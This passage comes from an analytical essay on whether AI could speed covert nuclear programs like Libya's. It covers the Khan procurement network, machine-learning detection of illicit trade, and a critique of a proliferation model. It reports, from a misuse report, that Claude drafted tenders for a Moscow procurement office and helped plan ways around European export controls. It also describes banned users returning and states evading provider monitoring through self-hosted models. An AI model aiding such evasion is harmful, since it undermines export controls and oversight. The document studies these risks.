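Libya could have afforded better pay. A hypothetical raise of $10,000 a year for 500 employees would have cost $50 million over ten years, while Libya spent hundreds of millions on the program. But higher pay only helps if someone checks attendance and gives people useful work, and Gaddafi had dismantled the institutions that would do this.

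The government also changed the bodies responsible for the program several times between 1986 and 2003, and told inspectors that it had lost administrative records in the process. One person ran the program from 1995 onward. It made the most progress in that period, but that was also when most of Khan's equipment arrived.

Some of the missing skills may have existed elsewhere in the state. Inspectors found that several government technical institutes had more relevant capabilities than the universities they visited. The institutes belonged to the same board that ran the weapons program, yet Libya said they had no part in it. It also said the program had no dealings with the organization that worked on missiles. Libya had reason to keep the list of people involved short, but if these statements are true, the program was short of staff partly because Libya didn't use people it already had.

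### When outside help gets in the way

Montgomery argues that the states that seek nuclear assistance are often the ones least able to use it, and that the assistance can even set them back. A design depends on conditions in the place where it was developed, such as which materials are easy to get and what local engineers know. A buyer that lacks those materials and skills has to import them too, which makes it dependent on its suppliers. It may also pass over a simpler method that its own people could have managed. Khan said that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how", though as their supplier he had an obvious reason to blame them for the failure.

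Libya is good evidence that outside help can achieve very little, but weaker evidence that it does harm. Montgomery's earlier article *Ringing In Proliferation* supports the first point, finding that Libya, Iran and North Korea had not significantly cut their development times. On the second, Libya's first centrifuge effort had produced nothing by 1992, so Khan did not derail a promising domestic project, and the machine that finally worked was one of his. Any harm is harder to see because it would lie in what never developed, such as a group of Libyan engineers who had learned by building something simple.

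Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He uses the case of Yugoslavia to argue that civil cooperation can weaken a state's capacity to build weapons by empowering its scientists and making it easier for them to leave.

Fuhrmann found nearly the opposite in *Spreading Temptation*, a statistical study of more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful assistance were more likely to start weapons programs and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. Some may have sought assistance because they already wanted a bomb, which would make the assistance look more influential than it was. But the two findings can both be right, because Fuhrmann's result is an average over many countries. Help that benefits most recipients may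 still be useless to those without the staff to use it, and the same could be true of AI.

### What AI would have had to work with

Libya sent staff to courses on several continents in general skills such as welding and quality control, but said that none of the courses gave them practice in assembling or running centrifuges. AI could have taught much of the general material at home, perhaps even to a technician with a second job. Judging by the biology trials, it would have been less able to replace the missing practice. It also could not have helped in a laboratory that had no staff to coach.

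Libya had few machines running before 2000, and it still had equipment in unopened boxes, so AI would have had few faults to diagnose. Libya also had little of the kind of written record that would have made AI useful in Iraq.

An AI planner could have flagged obvious risks, such as ordering thousands of centrifuges soon after getting one to work or buying a plant without instructions. But Libya sometimes had good advice without AI. The official who heard Khan's offer in 1984 judged the country's limits correctly. In 1995 scientists asked the government to buy equipment that the uranium processing plant needed before it could supply centrifuges, and the government never obtained it. The same request from an AI planner would have had no more authority than theirs.

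Help with assembling that plant would not have changed much either. It arrived in 1986 without instructions for assembly or operation, and Libya did not assemble it until 1998. Even if AI had made up for the missing instructions and Libya had assembled the plant in 1986, Libya would have had no use for it. The plant could not make the material that centrifuges use, and Libya had no working centrifuges to supply.

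### The case for a small core

A good counterargument is that AI might have made a small group of committed people productive enough to do the important jobs, so Libya would not have needed every employee to come to work.

Suppose a task needs five specialists in the laboratory on the same day, and each comes in 60% of the time. If their absences are unrelated, all five are there on only 8% of days. If AI lets two of them do the task, both are there on 36% of days. In a disciplined program where each person comes in 95% of the time, the same change raises the figure only from 77% to 90%. So if AI can shrink the team, the badly run program gains more.

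A small team is also easier to pay properly and to keep under one manager. Gaddafi could have done both for thirty people without rebuilding the Libyan state.

AI could also have helped Libya understand the documents it bought. The designs for the four unbuilt plants were very detailed, but the core and sensitive parts were missing, and the numbering of the boxes suggested that there had once been more of them. Libya could hardly have consulted the engineers whom inspectors traced, because they had not known who the client was. An AI system might have noticed the gaps before Libya paid for the designs, which would have saved money but not supplied the missing parts. The network's later material would have suited AI better, since much of it was electronic. The IAEA warned in 2008, long before today's language models, that the electronic format made sensitive information easier to use and spread.

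AI might also have reduced Libya's dependence on foreigners. A model on Libya's own computers would still have been available when the Egyptians went on strike and when the centrifuge expert left. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the complete weapons factory that Khan apparently promised, and thinks Libya would have been hostage to its supplier for the skills to run it. A local model could have reduced that dependence where Libya mainly needed advice, but Libya would still have relied on Khan for parts. If the model had been hosted abroad, a foreign company could have cut off access to it.

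This argument is strongest for calculation, analysis and purchasing. It is much weaker for production, because an enrichment plant needs operators and maintenance crews every day, even when its best people are absent. A small core staff with AI might have given Libya a working pilot project years earlier, but then faced the same shortage of people when it tried to expand.

AI also could not have sped up the deliveries. Senior Libyan officials estimated that the program was five years from a weapons capability when Libya gave it up. By the same arithmetic as for Iraq, Libya would have had to fit about 13.4 years of work, counting from the program's revival in July 1995, into 8.4 years. Everything, including shipments from abroad, would have had to go 1.6 times as fast. Braut-Hegghammer calls the five-year estimate clearly unrealistic. If the true figure was fifteen years, everything would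 have had to go 2.8 times as fast, assuming Libya would have finished eventually, which is doubtful.

### Ability or commitment?

A speed-up from AI would have mattered only if Libya's government was trying to finish the program. Braut-Hegghammer describes a divided regime in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*. Radicals, parts of the military and officials with a personal stake supported the program, and some of those officials allegedly profited from the black market purchases. An influential rival group wanted to trade the program away to end Libya's isolation and the sanctions on its oil industry. Libya had offered to discuss the program with the United States in the 1990s, while it was still making purchases for it. Montgomery suggests that the program may have been a bargaining chip as much as anything else.

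*They Will Laugh at Us* argues that Gaddafi was serious about the weapons program. He kept paying for equipment until the end of 2003, and the chapter finds few signs that he thought the program was worthless except as something to trade. His son Saif al-Islam and the program's last director both gave Braut-Hegghammer the five-year estimate. They had an interest in making Libya's concession look valuable, but they may have believed the estimate.

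Judging by his spending, Gaddafi wanted a bomb, but the empty laboratories suggest that he was not prepared to rebuild the institutions needed to make one. Buying from Khan let him pursue one without rebuilding them. AI would have appealed to him for the same reason, as another import that did not require giving more power to officials at home.

Libya may have left the weapon documents unread because it mainly wanted something to trade, or because it lacked people qualified to learn much from them. AI would have made the second explanation less convincing, because a first assessment would no longer have required a staff of specialists. If Libya had still not studied the documents, lack of interest would have been the more likely reason.

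A frank AI assessment of the program might have affected Gaddafi's decision to give it up more than it affected the engineering. Some of the officials whom Braut-Hegghammer interviewed thought that there had not been much of a program and that Libya had done well out of the deal to end it. Evidence that the bomb was much more than five years away would have strengthened their case, and Gaddafi might have traded the program away sooner. The officials who profited from the purchases would have had a strong motive to keep that evidence from him.

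## Secret procurement and its detection: AI on both sides

Libya could barely staff its laboratories, yet it ordered 10,000 centrifuges, because the Khan network did the buying. *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), an article from the British defense think tank RUSI, puts the order at around a million parts. States without the industry to make such parts need buyers who know the foreign market, and other governments try to catch those buyers. AI can now do some of the work on both sides.

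### What the brokers contributed

The network grew out of the friendships of A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. He then went home to run an enrichment laboratory and used his European contacts to supply it. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007) describes a web of friends, friends of friends, business partners and relatives that gradually began selling to other countries. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), whose officers investigated a factory that had made parts for Libya, called it "a loose network, without a rigid hierarchy".

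According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Libya's centrifuge know-how came from a single source, while intermediaries coordinated deliveries and subcontracted the manufacturing. The main organizer was B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had met Khan while selling air conditioners to his laboratory. Tahir's computer company handled shipments and payments. Khan reportedly treated him like a son and paid for his wedding, the only time most of the network's members gathered.

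Personal ties mattered because a cheated customer had little legal recourse. Tahir told the police that Libya had paid for some pipes that a middleman then failed to obtain. George Tenet, then the CIA director, recalled that the agency thought Khan had charged Libya $100 million, but the Libyans replied that they thought the price was $200 million.

Several of the middlemen were engineers who sold their expertise as well as goods. One planned a workshop for Libya and sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain to learn to use a machine. Another spent about a year and a half as a consultant at the Malaysian factory, installing equipment and advising the staff. The network also offered troubleshooting help once a customer's plant was running. Even so, some of the secondhand equipment it sold was so poor that Khan had to send replacements.

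Much of this account comes from Tahir's statements to the police, and he had reason to play down his own role. If it is broadly right, AI could take over the paperwork much more easily than the rest of the work. It can find companies that make a certain part and write to them, but it is much less likely to identify which owner would take a legal risk for an old friend. It might also detect that a quotation does not match an order, though someone would still have to inspect what arrived.

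### How the network came apart

Intelligence services suspected Khan long before they stopped him. Breivik and Toft report that the Dutch began watching him in the early 1970s, after he asked technical questions unrelated to his own projects. American officials persuaded them not to arrest him, so that they could keep monitoring him. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but the case collapsed two years later because nobody had properly served him with the summons. By the end of the 1980s, most of the middlemen who would work for him in the 1990s had already faced investigation or conviction for supplying Pakistan.

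Part of the failure to stop Khan was analytical. In the mid-1980s, Western intelligence reportedly noticed that he was ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed and could not understand why. A tool that compared his orders with other countries' programs might have suggested an answer. But the United States also waived its sanctions on Pakistan from 1981 to 1989 because it needed an ally against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, so for much of that decade a lack of information was probably not the main obstacle to stopping Khan.

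Informants were decisive in the end. By 2003, according to RUSI, Western intelligence had moles inside the network. On October 4 that year, the German-owned ship *BBC China* made an unscheduled stop at Taranto, Italy, on its way to Libya, and the authorities gave the captain the numbers of the five containers they wanted. The seizure gave the United States and Britain physical proof they could show without exposing all their sources.

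They used what they knew to press Pakistan as well as Libya. The journalist Gordon Corera told the Carnegie Council (2006) that Tenet had confronted President Pervez Musharraf with details of Khan's activities a few months before Libya gave up its program. A phone call from Secretary of State Colin Powell in January 2004 then ended Khan's career. The Butler review of British intelligence, whose conclusions The Independent published, called the uncovering of the network "a remarkable tribute".

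The seizure was a success, but it came late and was incomplete. The cargo was the fourth shipment from the Malaysian factory. The Arms Control Association reports that another container of centrifuge parts on the same ship "escaped the attention" of the people who seized the first five.

Malaysia's nuclear experts examined photographs of the seized parts but could not confirm that they were for centrifuges, because other industries could use similar parts. The police concluded that an investigator had to know about the network before drawing conclusions about the parts. Software given only a one-line description from a shipping record has much less information than those experts had.

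### A purchasing office in Moscow

Anthropic's misuse report describes a present-day buying operation, though a much smaller one. Its central figure, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, bought civilian and military goods, probably for Russian government and defense customers. None of the goods were specifically nuclear. They included magnetic sensors, several thousand solar wafers for spacecraft, oxygen systems for aircrews, and computing and encryption systems. The manager had also won a contract to build a hospital for a National Guard unit.

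Claude looked for suppliers in several countries, drafted requests for quotes in English, Chinese and Russian, and wrote tender specifications and letters about deliveries. Using browser-control tools, it collected prices for roughly 40 items per tender, merged the purchasing spreadsheets and copied the results into the office's project management software. Anthropic says this completely automated a workflow that would otherwise have required extensive manual work by a procurement clerk. Claude seems to have done some of a translator's work too. It also helped the manager plan ways around European export controls.

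This is good evidence that AI can take over clerical tasks in a purchasing office, but it does not show that the office obtained more goods. Anthropic does not report how many orders arrived or whether the bureau needed fewer staff. The manager already had the customers and contracts, and still decided what to buy. In the Khan network, Claude probably would not have replaced Tahir, but it would have replaced some of his office staff.

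AI may also save little time compared with how long a purchase takes. Suppose a clerk needs half an hour to price each of 40 items, or 20 hours per tender. If AI does the work instantly and the supplier delivers four months later, the buyer has saved half a working week. The benefit is larger for an office that runs many tenders at once and can't hire enough trustworthy clerks, which is a plausible problem for a secret program.

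Using AI to write to many more suppliers could also make a buyer easier to catch, because more people would have a chance to become suspicious. In an invented example where each supplier independently has a 1% chance of reporting a suspicious inquiry, the chance that at least one reports the buyer is 18% if the buyer contacts 20 suppliers and 63% if the buyer contacts 100.

An office with fewer clerks has fewer potential informants, and informants finally exposed Khan. But if the office uses a commercial AI service, the provider may hold a record of much of what those clerks would have known.

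### Machine learning on shipping records

Even careful buyers leave traces in trade and company records, many of which are public or for sale. Two American nonprofits, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), spent two years testing whether machine learning could find nuclear buyers in these records. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) reports the results of three approaches.

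Analysts did most of the first search by hand. They started with 55 organizations in Pakistan that the American or Japanese government had identified as buying for the nuclear program. They found those organizations' foreign suppliers, then looked for other Pakistani customers of the same suppliers. This produced 3,080 new names from about 36,000 shipments. The US Commerce Department later restricted exports to at least six that C4ADS had rated as particularly risky, adding them to its Entity List. Sharing a supplier with a weapons program is weak evidence on its own, so many of the other names may well have been ordinary businesses.

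The second approach used a model to identify companies that were already on government lists but appeared in shipping records under a misspelled or shortened name. It used addresses, goods and trading partners as well as names. The model found 12,000 shipments that ordinary screening had missed, roughly doubling the total, and saved about 200 hours of data preparation. In one batch of 6,179 new shipments, it flagged 46. Analysts reviewed them in about an hour and found two false positives.

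The result is impressive, but the model was poor at finding companies that nobody had listed yet. Matching names well is still worthwhile, because some listed buyers get past screening. In 2025, the design software company Cadence agreed to pay a $95 million penalty for selling to listed organizations in China that the US government links to the modernization of China's nuclear weapons.

To find new suspects, the researchers used an autoencoder, a model that learns to compress ordinary records and then reconstruct them. They trained it on shipments by companies with no reported link to a weapons program. If it later reconstructed a record badly, the record was unusual, and an analyst reviewed it. The method produced 50 leads from 4.3 million rows, and four of the companies the model had flagged were added to the Entity List during the project.

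One lead was a company about half an hour's drive from a nuclear laboratory and enrichment facility. It had no visible business online or in company registries, and it had imported machine tools and measuring devices. Manual analysis had missed it because it had no recorded trade with known suspects. The US government later took action against two of its suppliers.

Four companies out of 50 leads is 8%, which may understate the model's accuracy because governments are slow to list companies and sometimes choose not to. However, the share the model missed is unknown because nobody knows how many illicit buyers were in the 4.3 million rows. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who was not involved, said in Physics Today's *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation* that the project had identified "certain limited cases" where machine learning is useful. That seems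 fairer than Arterburn and colleagues' suggestion that proliferators may one day be unable to evade detection.

### Ten thousand false alarms

Illicit nuclear shipments are rare, so even an accurate tool produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million shipments are illicit, and a tool catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the legal ones. It raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about one alarm in 112 is real. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

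There are ways to reduce it, and each has a cost:

| Method | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search all million shipments once | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Check every alarm again with a second, equally accurate tool | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Search only 20,000 shipments from suspect suppliers, which include 60 of the illicit ones | 54 | 199 | 21% |

The second check works this well only if the two tools make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both read the same shipping records. The second check needs different information, such as company ownership or a tip from a supplier. Narrowing the search, roughly as C4ADS did in Pakistan, makes the list manageable but misses any buyer who uses suppliers nobody suspects.

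The base rate also helps explain why the name-matching model did so well. At least 44 of its 6,179 shipments were real matches, or about 0.7%, roughly 70 times the rate of illicit shipments in the example. At that higher rate, about 39% of the example tool's alarms would be true. A published accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how a tool would perform on a whole country's trade.

The burden of false alarms depends on how much work it takes to dismiss each one. The *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the main American export control agency, records 1,840 completed checks on the end users of exported goods, in 73 countries, as well as 705 detentions and 232 seizures of goods. At that rate of checks, visiting the buyer behind every alarm in the example would take more than five years. But one person could review all the alarms in about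 220 hours at the speed of the C4ADS analysts, who reviewed 46 shipments in an hour.

The analysts had an easier job because they mainly had to decide whether two names belonged to the same company. Finding out whether an unknown company is a front takes much longer. A language model could help by gathering registry entries, addresses and past shipments for each alarm, so that a person could quickly rule out the obvious mistakes. But the model might also dismiss real cases. If it dismissed a third of the true alarms, the tool would catch 60 of the 100 illicit shipments instead of 90.

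### Sorting goods and companies

Customs product codes are a poor way to narrow the search. According to WCO News, the magazine of the World Customs Organization, a controlled item may travel under many codes, and one code may cover several kinds of controlled item. Export controls often depend on technical specifications that customs descriptions hardly ever contain. Arterburn and colleagues found that screening by product code was of little use for finding new suspects. Nelson (2021), in *Machine Learning For Detecting Nuclear-related Strategic Trade*, adds that the trade is small, so models have few examples to learn from, and proposes models that match the text of product descriptions.

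Language models could not reliably assign even ordinary customs codes in 2025. *ATLAS* (2025) tested them on 200 American customs rulings, which each assign a ten-digit code to a product. GPT-5 Thinking got all ten digits right in 25% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13.5% and DeepSeek-R1 in 2.5%. Newer models may well do better, but even a correct customs code would not settle whether an export needs a license, because two versions of a machine can share a code when only one is precise enough to be controlled.

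Models seem better at sorting companies. In *Reassessing the role of intermediaries in exports* (2026), economists had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini classify wholesale and retail exporters as independent intermediaries, the export arms of larger groups, or parts of firms that also manufacture. All three models agreed on 56.4% of companies. The majority classification matched the researchers' manual classification for 97% of the 200 largest exporters and 90.7% of another group they checked.

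The 97% is probably too optimistic for this purpose, because a company that buys for a secret program is more likely to resemble a small, obscure trader than one of the 200 largest exporters. Being an intermediary is also not suspicious in itself. Intermediaries made up between half and two-thirds of the companies in the study, depending on the model, so an investigator who treated them all as suspects would again get many false alarms.

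### Cameras, satellites and inspectors

The IAEA uses AI mainly to help its staff get through material faster. Its *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, a summary of a January 2025 workshop, reports gains in sorting public information and reviewing surveillance footage from nuclear sites. It also states that AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. Accusing a government of breaking its commitments has serious consequences, so the agency needs a person who can explain the evidence.

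Reviewing surveillance footage suits AI comparatively well because the camera stays in one place and inspectors know what normal activity looks like. A general model is still not enough. In *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, Casado-Coscolla and colleagues (2026) train a separate model for each camera and area of interest because facilities vary so much and no existing models recognize the relevant objects. They tested the system at the nuclear inspectorates that would use it.

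Satellite images are harder to evaluate. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* reports that the agency already uses AI to analyze them, but warns that models need large, unbiased datasets and that someone could manipulate the images. The IAEA workshop recommended developing internal benchmarks for satellite analysis under safeguards conditions, which suggests the agency did not yet have a good measure of how often such models would err in its own work.

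Satellite images are also of limited use for detecting procurement, because they show buildings and not orders. The Malaysian factory had about 30 permanent staff and did ordinary precision engineering, so it would not have stood out from above. Images are more useful when combined with other records, as with the importer near the enrichment facility, but this depends on getting locations right. Argonne National Laboratory's *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models* found that ambiguous place names, vague descriptions and misinformation often make the locations that models extract from text unreliable.

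Useful tools may also take a long time to reach inspectors. Allison and Herzog (2025) observe in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that detection has tended to improve in bursts after a crisis, and that promising algorithms may go unused for years. The Khan affair led the IAEA to set up a unit to analyze covert nuclear trade, but Breivik and Toft put its staff at only about six specialists.

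### What an AI company can see

Commercial AI services have created a new source of warning. As Anthropic notes, governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have usually uncovered weapons work by piecing together evidence from recovered hardware and public sources. An AI company may see the search for a supplier before anyone places an order, and may also see its purpose, which shipping records seldom show. In briefings to the bureau's director, the Moscow manager openly described the effort as a way around European trade controls.

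Most requests reveal much less. Anthropic says procurement is particularly hard to police because each of the manager's requests seemed "individually mundane". Thousands of honest companies ask AI for quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, so a filter that judged each request separately would face an extreme form of the base-rate problem. Anthropic has to look at an account's work as a whole, which is more informative but also means examining more of its innocent customers' business.

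The users it catches may not be typical either. Anthropic says, in discussing biology, that users who openly state bad intent are often not very sophisticated. If that also holds for procurement, these cases are a better guide to careless buyers than to a well-run state program. But carelessness is common, and a government can learn a lot about even a well-run program from one careless contractor.

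Once an AI company finds such a user, it has to choose between closing the account and watching it, much as intelligence services had to choose between stopping Khan and watching him. Anthropic banned the Moscow account, added monitoring to detect attempts to return, and used the findings to improve its safeguards. A ban stops the help, but the user may get back in, as the operator in one of the biology cases did within days. The company may also lose sight of the operation. Watching for longer might reveal more of a network, but the Dutch and Americans watched Khan for decades while he sold centrifuges to Iran and Libya. A private company is also badly placed to decide how much help it can acceptably give a weapons buyer in exchange for intelligence.

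A state can avoid this scrutiny by using an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the files needed to run it. The state can then run the model on its own computers, where the developer can't see how it is used. The Chinese researcher in Anthropic's report who built software for attacking air defenses already had a self-hosted model on an internal network and used it alongside Claude. Such users may keep using commercial services if those are better or more convenient, which exposes them to scrutiny each time.

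Purchasing is one of the easier jobs to move to a private model, because writing letters and merging spreadsheets takes a less capable model than developing missile guidance. AI companies are therefore likely to get more warning of difficult engineering than of routine buying. To detect procurement, governments will still depend heavily on suppliers, since even a buyer with a private model has to write to a company abroad, where someone can report the inquiry.

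## The claim that AI will outrun detection, and its critics

AI helps both secret weapons programs and the people looking for them, but Allison and Herzog argue that the programs may gain more. They think language models may soon replace some of the skilled people a state needs to design a bomb and hide the work. They write that in the worst case, AI might match a whole weapons design team within a few years. Companies earn more from models that are good at all of science, so they also improve abilities that a weapons program could use, even though nobody sells them for that purpose. Detection tools have no similar market, and governments tend to improve them only after a crisis.

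### The model

Allison and Herzog model this argument by comparing two index numbers over time. The first represents how much technology helps proliferators. It starts at 20 and follows an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 120, because materials and physics limit what even excellent AI can achieve. The second represents the world's ability to detect secret programs. It starts at 50 and rises by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. They liken these increases to past advances such as routine high-resolution satellite imagery.

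The proliferators' index minus the detection index is the gap, which starts at −30. It determines the chance that the world detects a secret attempt to build a bomb:

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. The chance of detection never falls below 10%, since even a very well-hidden program may slip up. The model also assumes that states make 0.05 secret attempts a year, or one every twenty years. The expected number of undetected attempts is that rate multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, added up over ten years.

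The paper tests three speeds of AI growth, with doubling times of 36, 25 and 7 months before the ceiling begins to slow growth. It then adds a large program of investment in detection, which raises the detection index by 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6 and makes detection respond more sharply to the gap. In another version, states become up to four times as likely to attempt proliferation once proliferators are far ahead of detection.

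| AI growth | Year proliferators overtake detection | Expected undetected attempts in ten years | With detection investments | With states more willing to try | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Medium | 4.4 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Fast | 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

An expected 0.40 attempts means a 33% chance of at least one, and 1.44 means a 76% chance.

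The 0.40 is easy to check by hand. Under fast growth, the proliferators' index after t years is 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−1.19t)), which reaches 50 at about year 1.07. Detection is almost certain before then, and its probability drops to about 10% soon afterwards. That leaves 8.93 years in which 90% of attempts go undetected, and 0.05 × 0.90 × 8.93 is about 0.40.

The paper contains a sign error in equation 2. As printed, the equation makes detection more likely as proliferators pull ahead, when it should become less likely. Equation 5, given above, reverses the sign, and only that version fits the published results. Under equation 2, faster AI growth would reduce the number of undetected attempts, from about 0.32 with slow growth to 0.05 with fast growth. The wrong sign appears again in an appendix, but the calculations seem to have used the right one.

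### What the results depend on

In the formula, the chance of detection drops sharply when proliferators overtake detectors, from about 98% when detectors lead by ten points to 12% when proliferators do. If states' willingness to try stays constant, the expected number of undetected attempts is therefore roughly 0.045 for each remaining year after proliferators take the lead. The detection investments achieve so little under fast growth because they delay the overtaking by only about four months.

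Under slow growth, the switch also makes the investments look better than they are. At the end of the decade, when the model ends, the proliferators' index is 80 and the detection index is 82. Proliferators would take the lead about four months later. Over fifteen years with no further upgrades, the expected number would be about 0.2 instead of 0.00.

The model starts with a better than 99.99% chance of detecting a secret program, which is generous given that detection efforts missed most of Iraq's in the 1980s. A lower starting chance would add risk in the early years and make the later change smaller.

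Under the paper's formula, raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would lower the risk under fast growth by about 6%, not by half as the paper claims. The share of attempts that escape detection would fall only from 90% to 85%. The difference matters because Allison and Herzog rank raising this minimum among the most effective things governments could do.

The model also counts every attempt that escapes detection, whether or not it produces a bomb. A program like Libya's in the 1980s, which had no working centrifuge, would count as much as a successful one. In Hymans's tally, three of the nine decided projects since 1970 succeeded. If undetected attempts succeeded at the same rate, 0.40 attempts would produce about 0.13 new nuclear powers. The success rate might be higher for programs that nobody interrupts, or if AI helps as much as the paper suggests.

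Each attempt faces detection only once, however long it takes. Suppose instead that a program had a 10% chance of being detected each year. A seventeen-year program would then have about a 17% chance of staying hidden, and a five-year program about a 59% chance. If AI made programs much faster, they would be less likely to be detected, even if AI did nothing to conceal them.

### Does better AI mean better weapons programs?

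The model's most important assumption, built into its growth rates, is that secret programs improve in step with AI. The medium rate comes from the doubling of transistor counts and the time between two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o3. The fast rate comes from a trend in AI capabilities. Neither comes from a weapons program. The assumption needs evidence that secret programs can turn better AI into better work, which the beginners in the biology trials often could not do.

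The warning about fast AI growth depends on how much of the proliferators' gain above the starting 20 points reaches the program. Changing the model so that only half of it does lowers the fast-growth result slightly, from 0.40 to 0.36. If only 30% does, the result falls to about 0.02, because the proliferators' index levels off at 50 and never takes the lead. Nobody can say which share is realistic, since the points do not measure anything in the real world.

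If programs took five years to start benefiting from AI, the fast-growth result would drop to about 0.17, the same as under slow growth. Governments would have more time, but proliferators would still eventually take the lead.

The index also combines the ability to build a weapon with the ability to hide the work. Allison and Herzog define it as a measure of hiding, but many of the technologies they discuss mainly help with building. Better design software, for example, does not make an enrichment plant less visible. Monitors have long concentrated on fissile material because the final work on a weapon can take place in small laboratories, where it is hard to see. AI that helped with this final work would help at a stage where detection was already weak. Montgomery similarly argues that a building full of 3-D-printed centrifuges would give off as much heat as one full of conventional centrifuges.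 Heat probably helped analysts find a secret North Korean enrichment site.

Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 attempts a year by giving each of ten technologically advanced countries a 0.5% annual chance of an attempt. This raises a different problem, because those countries already know how to produce fissile material and should have the least need for AI to replace missing specialists. As a check, the paper counts secret programs discovered since 1991 in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Leaving out the two that began before 1991 gives about 0.06 a year. The two estimates are close, but they describe very different countries, and the second omits undiscovered programs.

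Allison and Herzog acknowledge many of their model's limits. They call it a way to structure analysis, not a forecast, and say they chose some influential parameters for plausibility, without a precedent to base them on. The model leaves out alliances, regional rivalries and domestic politics, and treats attempts as independent, although one country's bomb program may well prompt another's. They also note that AI expertise is often narrow, that models can be less reliable than human researchers, and that progress may soon slow.

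These caveats barely address whether a badly run program could use a very good model. The paper presents its slow-growth case as one in which AI itself stops improving much, although a skeptic could treat it as a rough stand-in for fast AI progress that programs are slow to absorb. The paper's policy advice follows from its own reading. Under fast growth, it recommends controls on AI models and efforts to reduce states' reasons for wanting the bomb, because better detection would no longer be enough.

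### Is AI easier to absorb than a centrifuge?

Montgomery (2025) announced his essay on emerging technologies about two weeks before the paper appeared. He thinks the hard part comes after a state acquires a technology. A nuclear program has many connected parts, so changing one means changing others. A program built around one way of enriching uranium may struggle to switch to another. Poor government, weak motives and institutions that resist change make this harder.

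Montgomery's evidence comes mostly from nuclear hardware and designs. States transferred sensitive nuclear technology at least fourteen times between 1958 and 2002, with limited success. He concludes that the Khan network, which should have been the best case for such help, slowed proliferation overall. Its customers had trouble using what they bought, and because their centrifuges shared the same parts, intelligence services learned what to look for. North Korea did better, choosing a superior design and probably making the parts at home by 2009. But its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the network did not materially speed up its first bomb.

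Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because it is a general-purpose commercial product, so states probably already have people who know how to use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where the drone-racing community became the core of the country's military drone operations. They also expect AI to pass on tacit knowledge automatically and to change much faster than past technologies.

This is a good reply about access and first use. The group in Yemen could start using an AI agent without waiting for a foreign supplier, and Los Alamos staff adopted their new model quickly. But Ukraine's hobbyists already knew how to fly small drones, which was the skill the army needed. An official who uses a chatbot every day has no comparable head start in running an enrichment plant. The drone pilots could also see immediately whether a flight had worked.

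The claim about tacit knowledge rests partly on research into other weapons. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which the paper cites, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They give the example of a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemistry to make an explosive. That case is a fair warning against assuming that amateurs cannot learn practical skills, but it is much weaker evidence about a state that has to find, train and keep hundreds of people at an industrial plant.

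Montgomery's argument also has a gap. He expects governments to respond to any technology that makes proliferation much easier, as they did by tightening export controls after they discovered Iraq's program and the Khan network. Allison and Herzog cite the same events as evidence that detection improves too late. Both are right about the history. Governments could react late and still be in time because the programs in Iraq and Libya were slow. If AI made such programs much faster, Montgomery would have less reason to expect the response to arrive in time. His reassurance, like the model, depends on how much AI speeds up a real program, which no one has measured.

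He also has reservations about using AI for detection. He says it seems at first to favor those looking for weapons programs, but he cites a machine-learning analysis of news articles that failed to spot known proliferation risks. He adds that proliferators could use AI to create false information as cover.

Herzog's later work puts more emphasis on states that are already capable. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) call the material constraints on nuclear weapons "considerable" and write that AI could eventually help technically advanced states get past obstacles. They consider the fear that AI will let a terrorist group or technically weak state bypass those barriers legitimate, but do not want it to define the field. Their view treats AI more as a complement to existing skill than as a substitute for missing skill. The passage is brief and was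 written with different co-authors, so it may not mean that Herzog has changed his mind.

Experts outside this debate also worry about detection. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. They report that new technology is weakening confidence that the world can find secret weapons programs, though the specialists' opinions varied. They set aside the question of whether AI helps actors with little capability, so the interviews support the claim about detection but not the claim that AI can replace skilled people. Some of the trends they describe could also expose a secret program, because phones and networked sensors reveal a great deal about what organizations do, and a weapons program's employees leave such traces too.

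### Stealing material and making it

AI developers and nuclear security experts often point out that the main obstacle to building a bomb is nuclear material, not information. This is reassuring about criminals, but it needs care when applied to states.

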